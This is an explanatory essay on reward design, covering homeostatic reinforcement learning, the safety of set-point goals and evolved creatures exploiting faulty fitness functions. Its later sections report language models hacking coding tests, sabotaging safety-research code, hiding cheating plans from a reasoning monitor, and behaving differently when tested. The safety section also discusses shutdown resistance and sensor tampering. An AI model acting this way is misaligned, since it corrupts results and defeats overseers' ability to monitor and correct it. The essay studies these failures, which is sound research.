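Suppose that a forager can learn one of three routines. It can stay at the food and collect 10 units of food, stay at the water and collect 10 units of water, or travel between them and collect 4 of each. Its reward is $w$ per unit of food and $1 - w$ per unit of water:

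| Weight on food, $w$ | Stay at food | Stay at water | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

Changing the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 completely reverses the forager's behaviour, and raising it further to 0.90 has no effect. No weight makes the forager travel, though travelling is the only routine that keeps it alive. A reward that penalises large deficits more than proportionally can fix this, and homeostatic reinforcement learning uses such a reward.

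The designer can also give each need its own learner and let the learners compete. In one method from Humphrys (1997), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, the winner is the learner that would lose the most if another learner chose the action. Suppose the hunger learner assigns 5 to eating and 1 to drinking, while the thirst learner assigns 8 to eating and 9 to drinking. The agent eats, even though the thirst learner's values are higher, because the hunger learner would lose 4 if the agent drank and the thirst learner would lose only 1 if it ate.

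In current language models, the training method can cancel the weight placed on one part of the reward. Developers often use group relative policy optimisation, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward has one term for a correct answer and another, with weight $w$, for correct formatting. If two attempts are both wrong and only one has the right format, their rewards are $w$ and 0. The method turns these into +1 and −1, whether $w$ is 0.1 or 10. The weight matters only in groups where the attempts also differ in correctness.

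Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues at Nvidia examined this method with several rewards in *GDPO* (2026). They found that it can give different combinations of rewards the same training signal, and that normalising each reward separately before adding them worked better on tool use, mathematics and coding. They also caution that raising the weight on one reward may not give it priority if another is much easier to earn, because the model may just learn the easy one. They suggest giving the easy reward only when the model has also earned the hard one, which sets the priority through a condition instead of a weight, much as Bryson's list did.

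## Drives as distances from a set point: homeostatic reinforcement learning

The forager with a fixed reward per unit of food and water never learned to travel between them, because its tenth unit of food earned as much reward as its first. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, proposed a reward that depends on how much the agent already has. This reward expresses Hull's idea of drive reduction as a number that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

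### From deviations to reward

The theory describes the body as a list of variables, such as energy, water and temperature, each with a set point. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and the set points:

$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The designer chooses $n$ and $m$. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

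$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$

Ackley and Littman's agents also learned from the change in a rating, but evolution had to find their rating function, whereas in homeostatic reinforcement learning it follows from the set points.

The exponents matter. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of its deficit. One unit of food then earns these rewards:

| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
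|---|---|---|---|
| Food deficit 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Food deficit 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Food at its set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Food deficit 3, water deficit 4 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The hungrier agent gets more reward from the same bite, and a full agent is punished for eating. In the last row, thirst cuts the value of food from 5 to 1.9, while a unit of water would earn 5.6, so the agent drinks first. Keramati and Gutkin derive all these effects for any $n > m > 1$ and compare them with animal experiments, in which hungry rats work harder for food and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

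The reward also makes the forager travel between food and water. If it needs 4 units of each per day and stays at the food, its water deficit is 20 after five days and its drive is 400. Travelling keeps the drive near zero.

A meal can also be too large. For an agent with a food deficit of 3, a meal of 3 units gives a reward of 9, a meal of 5 gives 5, and a meal of 7 gives −7. Older models that multiply hunger by the amount of food predict that a bigger meal is always better, so an experiment could distinguish them from the homeostatic model.

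### Why this reward keeps the body stable

Write $D_0$ for the drive at the start, $D_1$ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$

Each later drive appears twice. $D_1$, for example, counts once as $-D_1$ and once as $+\gamma D_1$. Collecting the terms gives

$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$

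The agent can't change $D_0$, so it can raise the total only by making later drives smaller. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the policy that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the formula also holds for an endless life in which the drive stays within some limit.

The second term is a weighted average of all future drives, with nearer ones counting for more. The total reward is thus the present drive minus that average, and it can never exceed $D_0$.

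Discounting is essential because without it, the total reward depends only on the drive's first and last values. An agent could come close to death and recover without lowering its total reward, and it would gain nothing from time spent at its set point. Suppose one agent's drive goes 4, 0, 0, 4 and then stays at 4, while another's is 4 throughout. The first gets rewards of 4, 0 and −4, and the second gets zero at every step. Without discounting, both total zero, even though the first agent spent two steps at its set point. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent's total is 4 − 0.81 × 4 = 0.76, and the second's is still zero.

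*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* derives the same reward by solving a more general problem, which suggests the formula is more than a convenient choice.

The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that an agent will survive long enough to learn it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that began 30 units from their set point, knew nothing, and moved one unit up or down on each trial. One agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one would have died if death had been at 50. A random walk often returns to places the agent has already been, and by then the agent has learned that stepping outward from there is punished. This protection depends on small steps, because an agent that can fall off a cliff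 in one move has no chance to learn first.

### Acting before the need arises

Because the agent learns from future drives as well as present ones, it can act before its state moves away from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin tested this on an experiment from 1980, in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. The ethanol clearly lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

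In the simulation, an agent could respond to the cue by raising its temperature or doing nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later. On average across 500 agents, warming became steadily more common. When the ethanol stopped, these agents overheated too.

A small example shows why warming in advance gives the agent a higher return. Suppose the ethanol lowers the temperature by 2 degrees for one step, and the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point. An agent that does nothing has drives of 0, 0, 4 and 0, which give a discounted return of −0.36 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that warms itself beforehand is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so its drives are 0, 1, 1 and 0 and its return is −0.19. It takes a penalty of 1 at the first step to avoid a penalty of 4 at the second.

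Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin add that an agent may let one variable get worse to repair another. They give the example of fever, in which the body tolerates a high temperature for a while because it helps clear an infection. Someone who measured only temperature would conclude that regulation had failed.

### Why tasty food leads to overeating

Digestion is slow, so an agent would struggle to learn which action had fed it if it had to wait for its energy level to rise. Keramati and Gutkin assume that taste and smell provide an immediate estimate of how a mouthful of food will affect the body. The reward depends on this estimate, while the body's state changes according to the food's actual effect.

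The model explains a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that drank the water learned to peck the key and kept pecking until they were no longer thirsty. Animals that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach never learned to peck it. In the model, water that an animal can't taste has an estimated effect of zero and so produces no reward, although it still quenches thirst.

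The theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average. Saccharin breaks this condition because it tastes as if it will supply energy. For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward:

$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K) + T$

where $K$ is the food's real effect on the body. Suppose that each bite adds one unit of energy and that the drive is again the square of the deviation. Without a bonus, the agent stops at the set point, because the next bite would earn −1. With a bonus of 4, the next two bites earn 3 and 1, and the agent stops two units above the set point.

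Algebraically, the bonus has exactly the same effect as a gauge that reads the energy level $T/2K$ units too low, here two units, so the agent overeats. Raising the set point by two units would have the same effect. A designer who wanted to stop the overeating therefore couldn't tell from the agent's eating habits whether to repair the gauge, remove the bonus or lower the set point.

### Deep-learning versions

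In the original theory, the body changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent can stop acting for good once it reaches its set point. They gave the body its own dynamics, so that resources run down over time, and extended the theory to continuous time.

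*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on an agent that had to find two hidden resources in a square arena. Neural networks learned how its body worked and how much future drive to expect. The agent could walk, run and sleep, and too much fatigue immobilised it. Both resources ran out at first, but after about 3,000 steps neither fell below 1, and the levels later stayed near the set points of 1 and 2. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no statistics over repeated runs.

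With deep learning, researchers can also use the same reward to train an agent's movements. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida et al. (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards for controlling a simulated body and got the best results when the reward was the reduction in drive.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, then asked whether such agents feed like real animals over long periods. Their simulated robot has four legs and eight joints, and it lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food. Each colour supplies a different nutrient. Eating a ball raises the level of its nutrient by 0.1, and each level falls by 0.00015 per step, so one ball lasts about 670 steps, or 33 seconds. The robot dies if either level moves more than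 1 from its set point. Its reward is the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. The reward has no term for walking or finding food, so the robot had to learn both.

Biologists test how animals balance nutrients by offering them only one food with a fixed, unbalanced mixture. Say an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue, but its only food contains three times as much red as blue. It has to eat too much red, too little blue, or both. Biologists have described three ways in which animals compromise:

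| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near to the target as possible | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: eat enough blue and ignore red | 30 | 10 |

The robots reproduced all three patterns, which are known from locusts, with the same reward function but different metabolisms. Robots whose bodies used the two nutrients separately followed the first rule. Those that could convert an excess of one nutrient into the other followed the second, and those that discarded any excess red followed the third. Changing the body alone changed the robots' behaviour, much as Walter's choice of photocells did for his tortoises.

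The researchers also varied the drive weights, from equal to 16 times as much on blue as on red. As the weight on blue rose, robots with the first kind of metabolism moved gradually towards the third rule. The best blue intake in the example above also rises gradually, from 4 at equal weights to 5.4 at 4 to 1 and 7.6 at 16 to 1. This makes the behaviour much easier to control than it was under the forager's linear reward, where a new weight either reversed the behaviour or had no effect.

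In the tests, red and blue balls had identical contents, but robots short of blue nutrient still collected blue balls, even when these contained mostly red nutrient. They ate more of the red nutrient than the first rule predicts. The robots relied on color because it had been a reliable cue during training, just as the Khepera drove to the lamp after Floreano had moved the lamp away from the charger. The results also have selection bias, because the researchers averaged only over robots that survived the 8,000-step test and left out food mixtures that killed too many of them.

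Homeostatic agents have also controlled real hardware. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, a social robot called Mini kept its well-being at about 90 out of 100 over 300 time steps. It couldn't reach 100 because it could serve only one need at a time while the others got worse. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues lists further systems that learn from camera images. It also highlights work by Dulberg and colleagues in which using a separate learner for each need improved performance in complex worlds. But many experiments are still small. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly et al., 2026) studied how an agent on a 6 by 6 grid should divide its attention between bodily signals, in episodes of at most 60 steps.

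### Are set-point goals safer?

Some researchers think AI systems in general should have goals of this kind. Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that an agent with several set points has less reason to go to extremes than one that maximises a quantity without limit. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips can stop at 100. A huge effort on one goal would pull it away from the others. And once all its needs are met, it has little reason to prevent people from giving it new targets.

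The theorem partly supports this. An agent at its set point has a drive of zero, so its total future reward can't be above zero, and it loses nothing if switching it off only ends its rewards. But a hungry agent expects its drive to fall, and if switched off it would lose the reward for reducing that drive. Whether an agent of this kind has a reason to resist being switched off therefore depends on how its present drive compares with the average drive it expects, so the best time to interrupt it is after it has eaten.

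An agent at its set point doesn't stay there, because its body keeps using up resources. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, discuss homeostasis as an open-ended objective. An agent may also prepare for future needs, and a set point for energy in its body doesn't limit how much food it stores. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated agents planned ahead when resources were sparse, apparently by stocking up.

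A limited goal, such as reaching a set point, can justify unlimited effort if there is always some chance of failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make exactly one million paperclips and keeps recounting them in case it has made a mistake. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that this is probably easy to prevent, either by rounding the agent's estimate of its chance of success or by adding a small penalty for each further action.

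A reader of Pihlakas's post objected that an agent could get around such a penalty on effort. An agent that wants 100 paperclips in a bin but finds all effort slightly unpleasant could copy its own program, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build a fortress around the bin. Pihlakas replied that making the copy would itself take effort, that the original agent should be answerable for what the copy does, and that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This reply concedes the main point, because the original agent stays modest only if the penalty covers everything its copies do, and a set point doesn't ensure that.

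Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made a related argument about agents that accept any plan whose expected result is good enough. One of his readers imagined such an agent on a game show, with a target of 9 paperclips. It gets 8 if it loses a coin toss, and if it wins, it can take 9 or wait for 10. Since it would settle for 9, it expects only 8.5 before the toss. If it turned itself into a maximiser, it would wait for 10 and expect 9, which meets the target. The argument doesn't apply directly to homeostatic agents, because they are already maximisers. They maximise a quantity that has an upper limit, but they still gain from removing the last small deviation if doing so has no downside.

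Accepting a "good enough" outcome also doesn't remove the advantage of keeping options open, according to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one example, two outcomes lie on one side of a choice and a third lies on the other. They are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. Averaged over all six ways of assigning the values, it chooses the side with two outcomes two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser would. The result concerns averages over many possible goals, so a carefully chosen set point could still be an exception.

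Most useful agents must combine homeostatic drives with tasks whose reward may have no upper limit. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for internal deviations to the task reward, and suggests that task success may then be unable to make up for a severe internal failure. A penalty with a fixed weight can't guarantee this, because if a severe deviation subtracts 100 points, a task worth 101 points still outweighs it. A firm limit on deviations would work better. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach with language models by maximising one objective while requiring the others to meet thresholds, but leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation of the reward.

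Set points can also conflict or be impossible to reach. Pihlakas warns that a need that can never be satisfied may take all of an agent's attention. In the drive formula with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, such a need also shrinks the reward for meeting other needs. Food that reduces a deficit from 3 to 2 normally earns 5, but it earns only 0.3 if the agent also has a deficit of 10 that it can't repair. Pihlakas (2024) built small test worlds for problems like these in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, and he and others have since tested language models on homeostatic tasks.

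An agent that can learn to counteract ethanol before the injection can also learn to counteract people whose arrival predicts a disturbance. Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept new set points but lists resistance to such changes as an unsolved problem.

When an operator changes an agent's set point, what the agent learns depends on how the program calculates reward. With a squared drive, raising a satisfied agent's set point by 5 units raises its drive from 0 to 25. If the program treats this as an ordinary change in drive, the agent gets a punishment of 25 and learns to avoid whatever led to it. If the program instead measures the states before and after the change against the new set point, the change itself brings no punishment. The agent can then earn a reward of 25 by making up the deficit, which gives it a reason to provoke such changes. The drive formula doesn't settle which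 method to use, because Keramati and Gutkin assume a fixed set point.

**Tampering with the sensors.** The reward depends on the measured drive, so the best possible policy brings that measurement to zero at once and keeps it there. If an agent can make its energy gauge read "full" permanently, eating can't earn it any more reward. A commenter on Armstrong's essay made a similar point about an agent that must keep its estimate of success above a threshold. Once it reaches the threshold, it can disable its sensors so that no new evidence lowers the estimate. An animal that did this would starve and leave no descendants, but a robot whose owner keeps it charged could continue indefinitely with a broken gauge.

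## Creatures that gamed their fitness function

While a homeostatic agent can misjudge what its body needs or tamper with its gauge, an evolving population can go wrong because the experimenter's fitness function is faulty and selection multiplies whatever scores well. For a long time researchers mostly shared such stories at conferences, since spoiled runs are rarely publishable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 accounts from people who ran the experiments. It first appeared in 2018 and was published in a journal in 2020.

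### Falling instead of walking

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. Body and network evolved together, typically in populations of 300, with the best fifth surviving each generation. Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

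A creature shaped like a rigid pole 20 metres tall can move its centre 10 metres sideways by falling over, an average of 1 metre per second over ten seconds. A clumsy early walker that covers 5 metres in that time scores half as much. The pole is also easier to improve, because a mutation that lengthens a block raises its score directly, while better walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

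A longer trial would favour the walker. Over 100 seconds, the same pole would average only 0.1 metres per second, while the walker would still average 0.5. Sims instead first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking. A pole was therefore already lying on the ground when scoring began. With this change he got creatures that shuffled, hopped or crawled like inchworms.

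Peter Krcah tried a similar repair with less success. He bred creatures to jump, at first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. To rule out these towers, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, originally its lowest block, high into the air.

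### Energy from the simulator

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a different fault. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates the next position and speed of each body part as if its present speed and acceleration stayed constant for the whole time step. For a part that swings on a springy joint, this adds a little energy at every step. If the part swings at angular frequency $\omega$ and the step lasts $\Delta t$, its energy changes by

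$E_{\text{next}} = E\,(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)$

With a simulation time step of a thousandth of a second, a body part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. One that swings ten times a second has about 50 times its initial energy after one second, if nothing absorbs it. Selection therefore favoured creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The jumping creatures exploited an error in how the simulation handled collisions. Knocking two corners of their bodies together in a certain way threw them into the air.

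After Sims corrected these errors, creatures evolved physically possible ways of moving. His published system uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem two decades later with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells that the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which drove the robots along in a fast, vibrating glide. To get realistic movement, the team had to increase the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum body size and adjust the calculation of the time step.

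### Births that cost nothing

A population can also exploit a world that has no fitness function. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat simulated world whose organisms see, eat, mate and fight. The simulator draws the view from each organism's position and feeds the pixels to that organism's neural network. A start-up phase may use a score to keep the population going, but once the organisms replace their own numbers by mating, fitness is implicit in which ones survive and reproduce.

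In early versions of Yaeger's Polyworld simulation, parents did not have to give their offspring any energy. Groups evolved that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", which stayed close to their parents and children, mated with them, fought them, killed them and ate the bodies.

If, for example, each newborn arrives with 50 units of energy and mating uses 5 units from each parent, the parents use 10 units to produce a child and gain 50 by eating its body. If they also have to supply the child's 50 units, they use 60 and can recover at most 50. Yaeger made parents supply their child's energy, and the cannibalism dwindled to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where organisms that steered badly tended to collect.

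The cannibalism in these groups was mostly a side effect, although popular retellings say that the organisms bred in order to eat their young. When Yaeger changed the simulation so that dead organisms left no food, the same groups still evolved, and he concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by. That makes sense if parents lose no energy when they give birth, because every newborn then brings in energy that no organism had to collect, and it can soon mate with a neighbour. The lack of this energy loss explains why the groups were so common. Yaeger's evidence is observational, since he identified the groups by watching many simulations and gave no counts.

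### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, scoring each candidate higher the more user-supplied tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

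In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files. The experimenters' comparison code counted missing files as a perfect match, so every other program then got a perfect score as well.

Lehman and colleagues write that better fitness functions, or bans on certain behaviour, eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these cases. But in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) systematically checked GenProg's results on 105 defects in real software and found correct repairs for only 2, whereas earlier work had reported repairs for 55.

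Many of the original tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Even among the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Some of these deletions removed security checks. To see how much the evolutionary search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It found correct repairs for 3 defects.

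They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed the bad patches, and it produced no patches. One likely reason is that the changes GenProg could make rarely included a correct one. Another is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test to begin with, so the score didn't measure whether a candidate was getting closer to a repair. Fixing the measure improved the sorting program and the falling creatures only because the search could find better solutions.

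### Three causes

The falling creatures and the empty list resulted from a wrong measure, the twitching swimmers from wrong physics, and the cannibals from a missing cost. Other cases in the collection fit the same three causes:

| What people wanted | What evolved | Cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn which items are poisonous | Networks that ate every second item, because food and poison always alternated | Wrong measure | Random order solved it |
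| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at a single point | Wrong physics | After a patch, the next result broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up |
| Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a ship | A force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero | Wrong physics | The case led to work on finding software faults by evolution |
| A better set of lenses | A design with a lens over 20 metres thick | Missing cost | No repair reported |
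| Program repairs that use little processor time | Programs that slept forever | Missing cost | New scores or bans on the behaviour |

The boundaries between these causes are loose, since one could equally say that Sims failed to penalize his creatures for their starting height. Identifying the cause still helps in choosing a remedy. Extra tests, for example, would not have stopped the twitching swimmers, because they did swim fast in the simulator.

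### Organisms that behaved differently in a test

In Avida, the organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors. The system gives them numbers, and an organism that performs certain calculations on these numbers runs faster, so it copies itself sooner.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to know how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) explains why this is interesting. When mutations are frequent, the winner may not be the fastest copier. Selection can instead favour a group of related genomes that copy themselves well on average, mutants included. To study this kind of robustness separately, Ofria needed a population in which nobody could gain by copying faster, so he set up a screen:

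1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to climb. Ofria eventually realised that he had been supplying the same numbers in every test, and that organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers. The test removed only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so these organisms passed. Back in the main population, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves quickly.

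None of this requires an organism to know that it is in a test. A mutation that makes an organism halt on a few numbers does little harm if those numbers seldom come up in normal life, so it can spread by chance. Once an organism has the halting mutation, any later mutation that speeds up copying will get past the screen that would otherwise delete it.

Ofria then drew the test numbers at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This removed the cue and helped somewhat, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the useful calculations at random, only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow enough to pass the test. If it passed, it stayed in the population and ran faster than its ancestors about half the time.

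Repeating the test would have made this harder but not impossible. An organism that performs the calculation half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests. One that performs it 5% of the time gains much less, but has a 60% chance of passing all ten ($0.95^{10}$). Small improvements could therefore still get through the screen and add up over many generations.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Because the system now measured replication in the main population, an organism could no longer survive by replicating slowly in a separate test and quickly elsewhere.

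The story rests on Ofria's own account, which includes no figures for how many populations did this or how long it took. He told it long before the collection appeared, and Discover published an early version in 2005.

### How often does this happen?

The collection doesn't show how often creatures game their fitness functions. Its organisers asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose the best. Nobody counted the runs in which a fitness function worked as intended. The true rate could be higher or lower than the stories suggest, because the selection favours striking and funny cases, while ordinary publishing leaves out most failures. Lehman and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

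DeepMind (2020) compiled about 60 examples of this behaviour, which it calls specification gaming, from evolution and reinforcement learning. The list has the same limitation. Such lists show that a behaviour can occur and are useful for checking a new design. The GenProg study gives better evidence of frequency because it examined a fixed set of defects, but its figures apply only to that kind of program repair.

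The same process also produced welcome surprises. One team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, so that a damaged robot would have alternatives to try. They assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but a simulated robot did so by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. In another experiment, Avida organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients whose end they could not sense. The experimenters expected every organism to take at least one penalised step past the end, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly there.

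Researchers rewarded Avida organisms for simple logical operations and gave larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was comparing two binary numbers digit by digit, and the shortest program Ofria could write for it took 19 instructions. According to Discover, this ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved without rewards for the simpler operations. When the experimenters limited the supply of numbers so that several kinds of organism could coexist, the ability evolved in all 50 populations and in a fifth of the time.

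Selection works the same way in all of these cases. The elbow-walker would have counted as a cheat if the experimenters had wanted to keep the robot's back clean. A designer who blocks every unexpected solution will therefore lose some good ones.

### Reward hacking in language models

When language models train on programming tasks, the automatic test that decides their reward works much like GenProg's fitness function. Models have learned similar tricks, such as writing code that only handles the tested cases or interfering with the test itself. (Rewards based on human ratings invite exploits of their own.)

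Even a rare hack can soon dominate the reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task succeeds 5% of the time and a hack always succeeds. If 5 of 100 attempts are hacks, they produce 5 successes, and the 95 honest attempts also produce about 5. About half of the successes that training reinforces are then hacks, and that share grows as training continues.

Unlike the stories about evolved creatures, some of this evidence shows how often the hacking happened. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the task in about 30% of 128 runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of more than 1,000 runs on a broader set. METR suggested this was partly because the model could read the scoring code in the first set. In one task, asking the model to solve the problem as intended had little effect on how often it hacked.

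ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues released later that year, measures cheating more directly. They altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counted as a cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at ordinary tasks, while giving models read-only access to the tests was a workable compromise. Both sets of figures depend heavily on the tasks and describe models that developers have since replaced.

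More worryingly, a model that learns to hack may also become worse in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks they knew could be hacked. As the model learned to hack, it also behaved worse in quite different situations, without being trained to. It scored worse on tests of deception and cooperation with people who had harmful aims, among others, and when asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

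The evolved creatures show no sign of this effect. A pole-shaped creature that scores well by falling over does not become more likely to cheat at swimming. One plausible explanation is that a language model's training text includes a great deal about people who cheat, so training it to cheat also strengthens other behaviour associated with cheats. The study shows that the effect can occur under realistic training, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the hacks and chose the vulnerable tasks.

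Their attempts at a remedy had mixed results:

- **Ordinary safety training** on conversations made the model behave well in conversations. It still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so the problem had moved to where the training did not reach. More varied safety training worked better.
- **Preventing the hacks** also prevented the wider effects, but this requires developers to find the hacks first.
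- **Inoculation prompting** tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model hacked in over 99% of attempts, yet the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The last result fits the explanation above, since a model with permission to hack is not learning to break rules. The drawback of giving permission is that the model still hacks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) partly confirms the finding and complicates the remedy. Misalignment again rose when models began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Inoculation prompts kept scores close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on synthetic documents in which hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, maintained it under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably.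 But the belief did not protect it from the wider misalignment, so a model can evidently say that hacking is harmless and still become misaligned by learning to hack.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour behind contextual triggers, so a model seems well behaved until its input contains the right cue. Maxime Riché and a co-author raised a related doubt about inoculation prompting in February 2026. If a model always sees a certain prompt while it learns to misbehave, it may tie the misbehaviour to that prompt. A final test without the prompt would then make the training look safer than it was. To check for this, researchers have to test models both with and without cues from training.

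In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read a model's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This caught far more reward hacking than watching the actions alone. The researchers then lowered the reward when the monitor flagged a plan, which made the monitor part of the fitness function. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept hacking and stopped mentioning its intention. The researchers recommended leaving the reasoning out of the reward so that people could still learn from it.

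### Evolutionary searches with language models

Eureka and REvolve use language models to propose reward functions. Other systems use them to propose changes to whole programs, and if the test is weak, these searches are as open to exploits as GenProg's was.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics chips. The fitness function rewarded fast, correct programs, and Sakana reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers soon ran one program with a reported 150-fold speed-up under a different test and found that it was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the search had exploited a fault in how its test handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. This was much the same failure as the deleted answer files. The company strengthened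 its test, revised its claims and later published a more robust benchmark.

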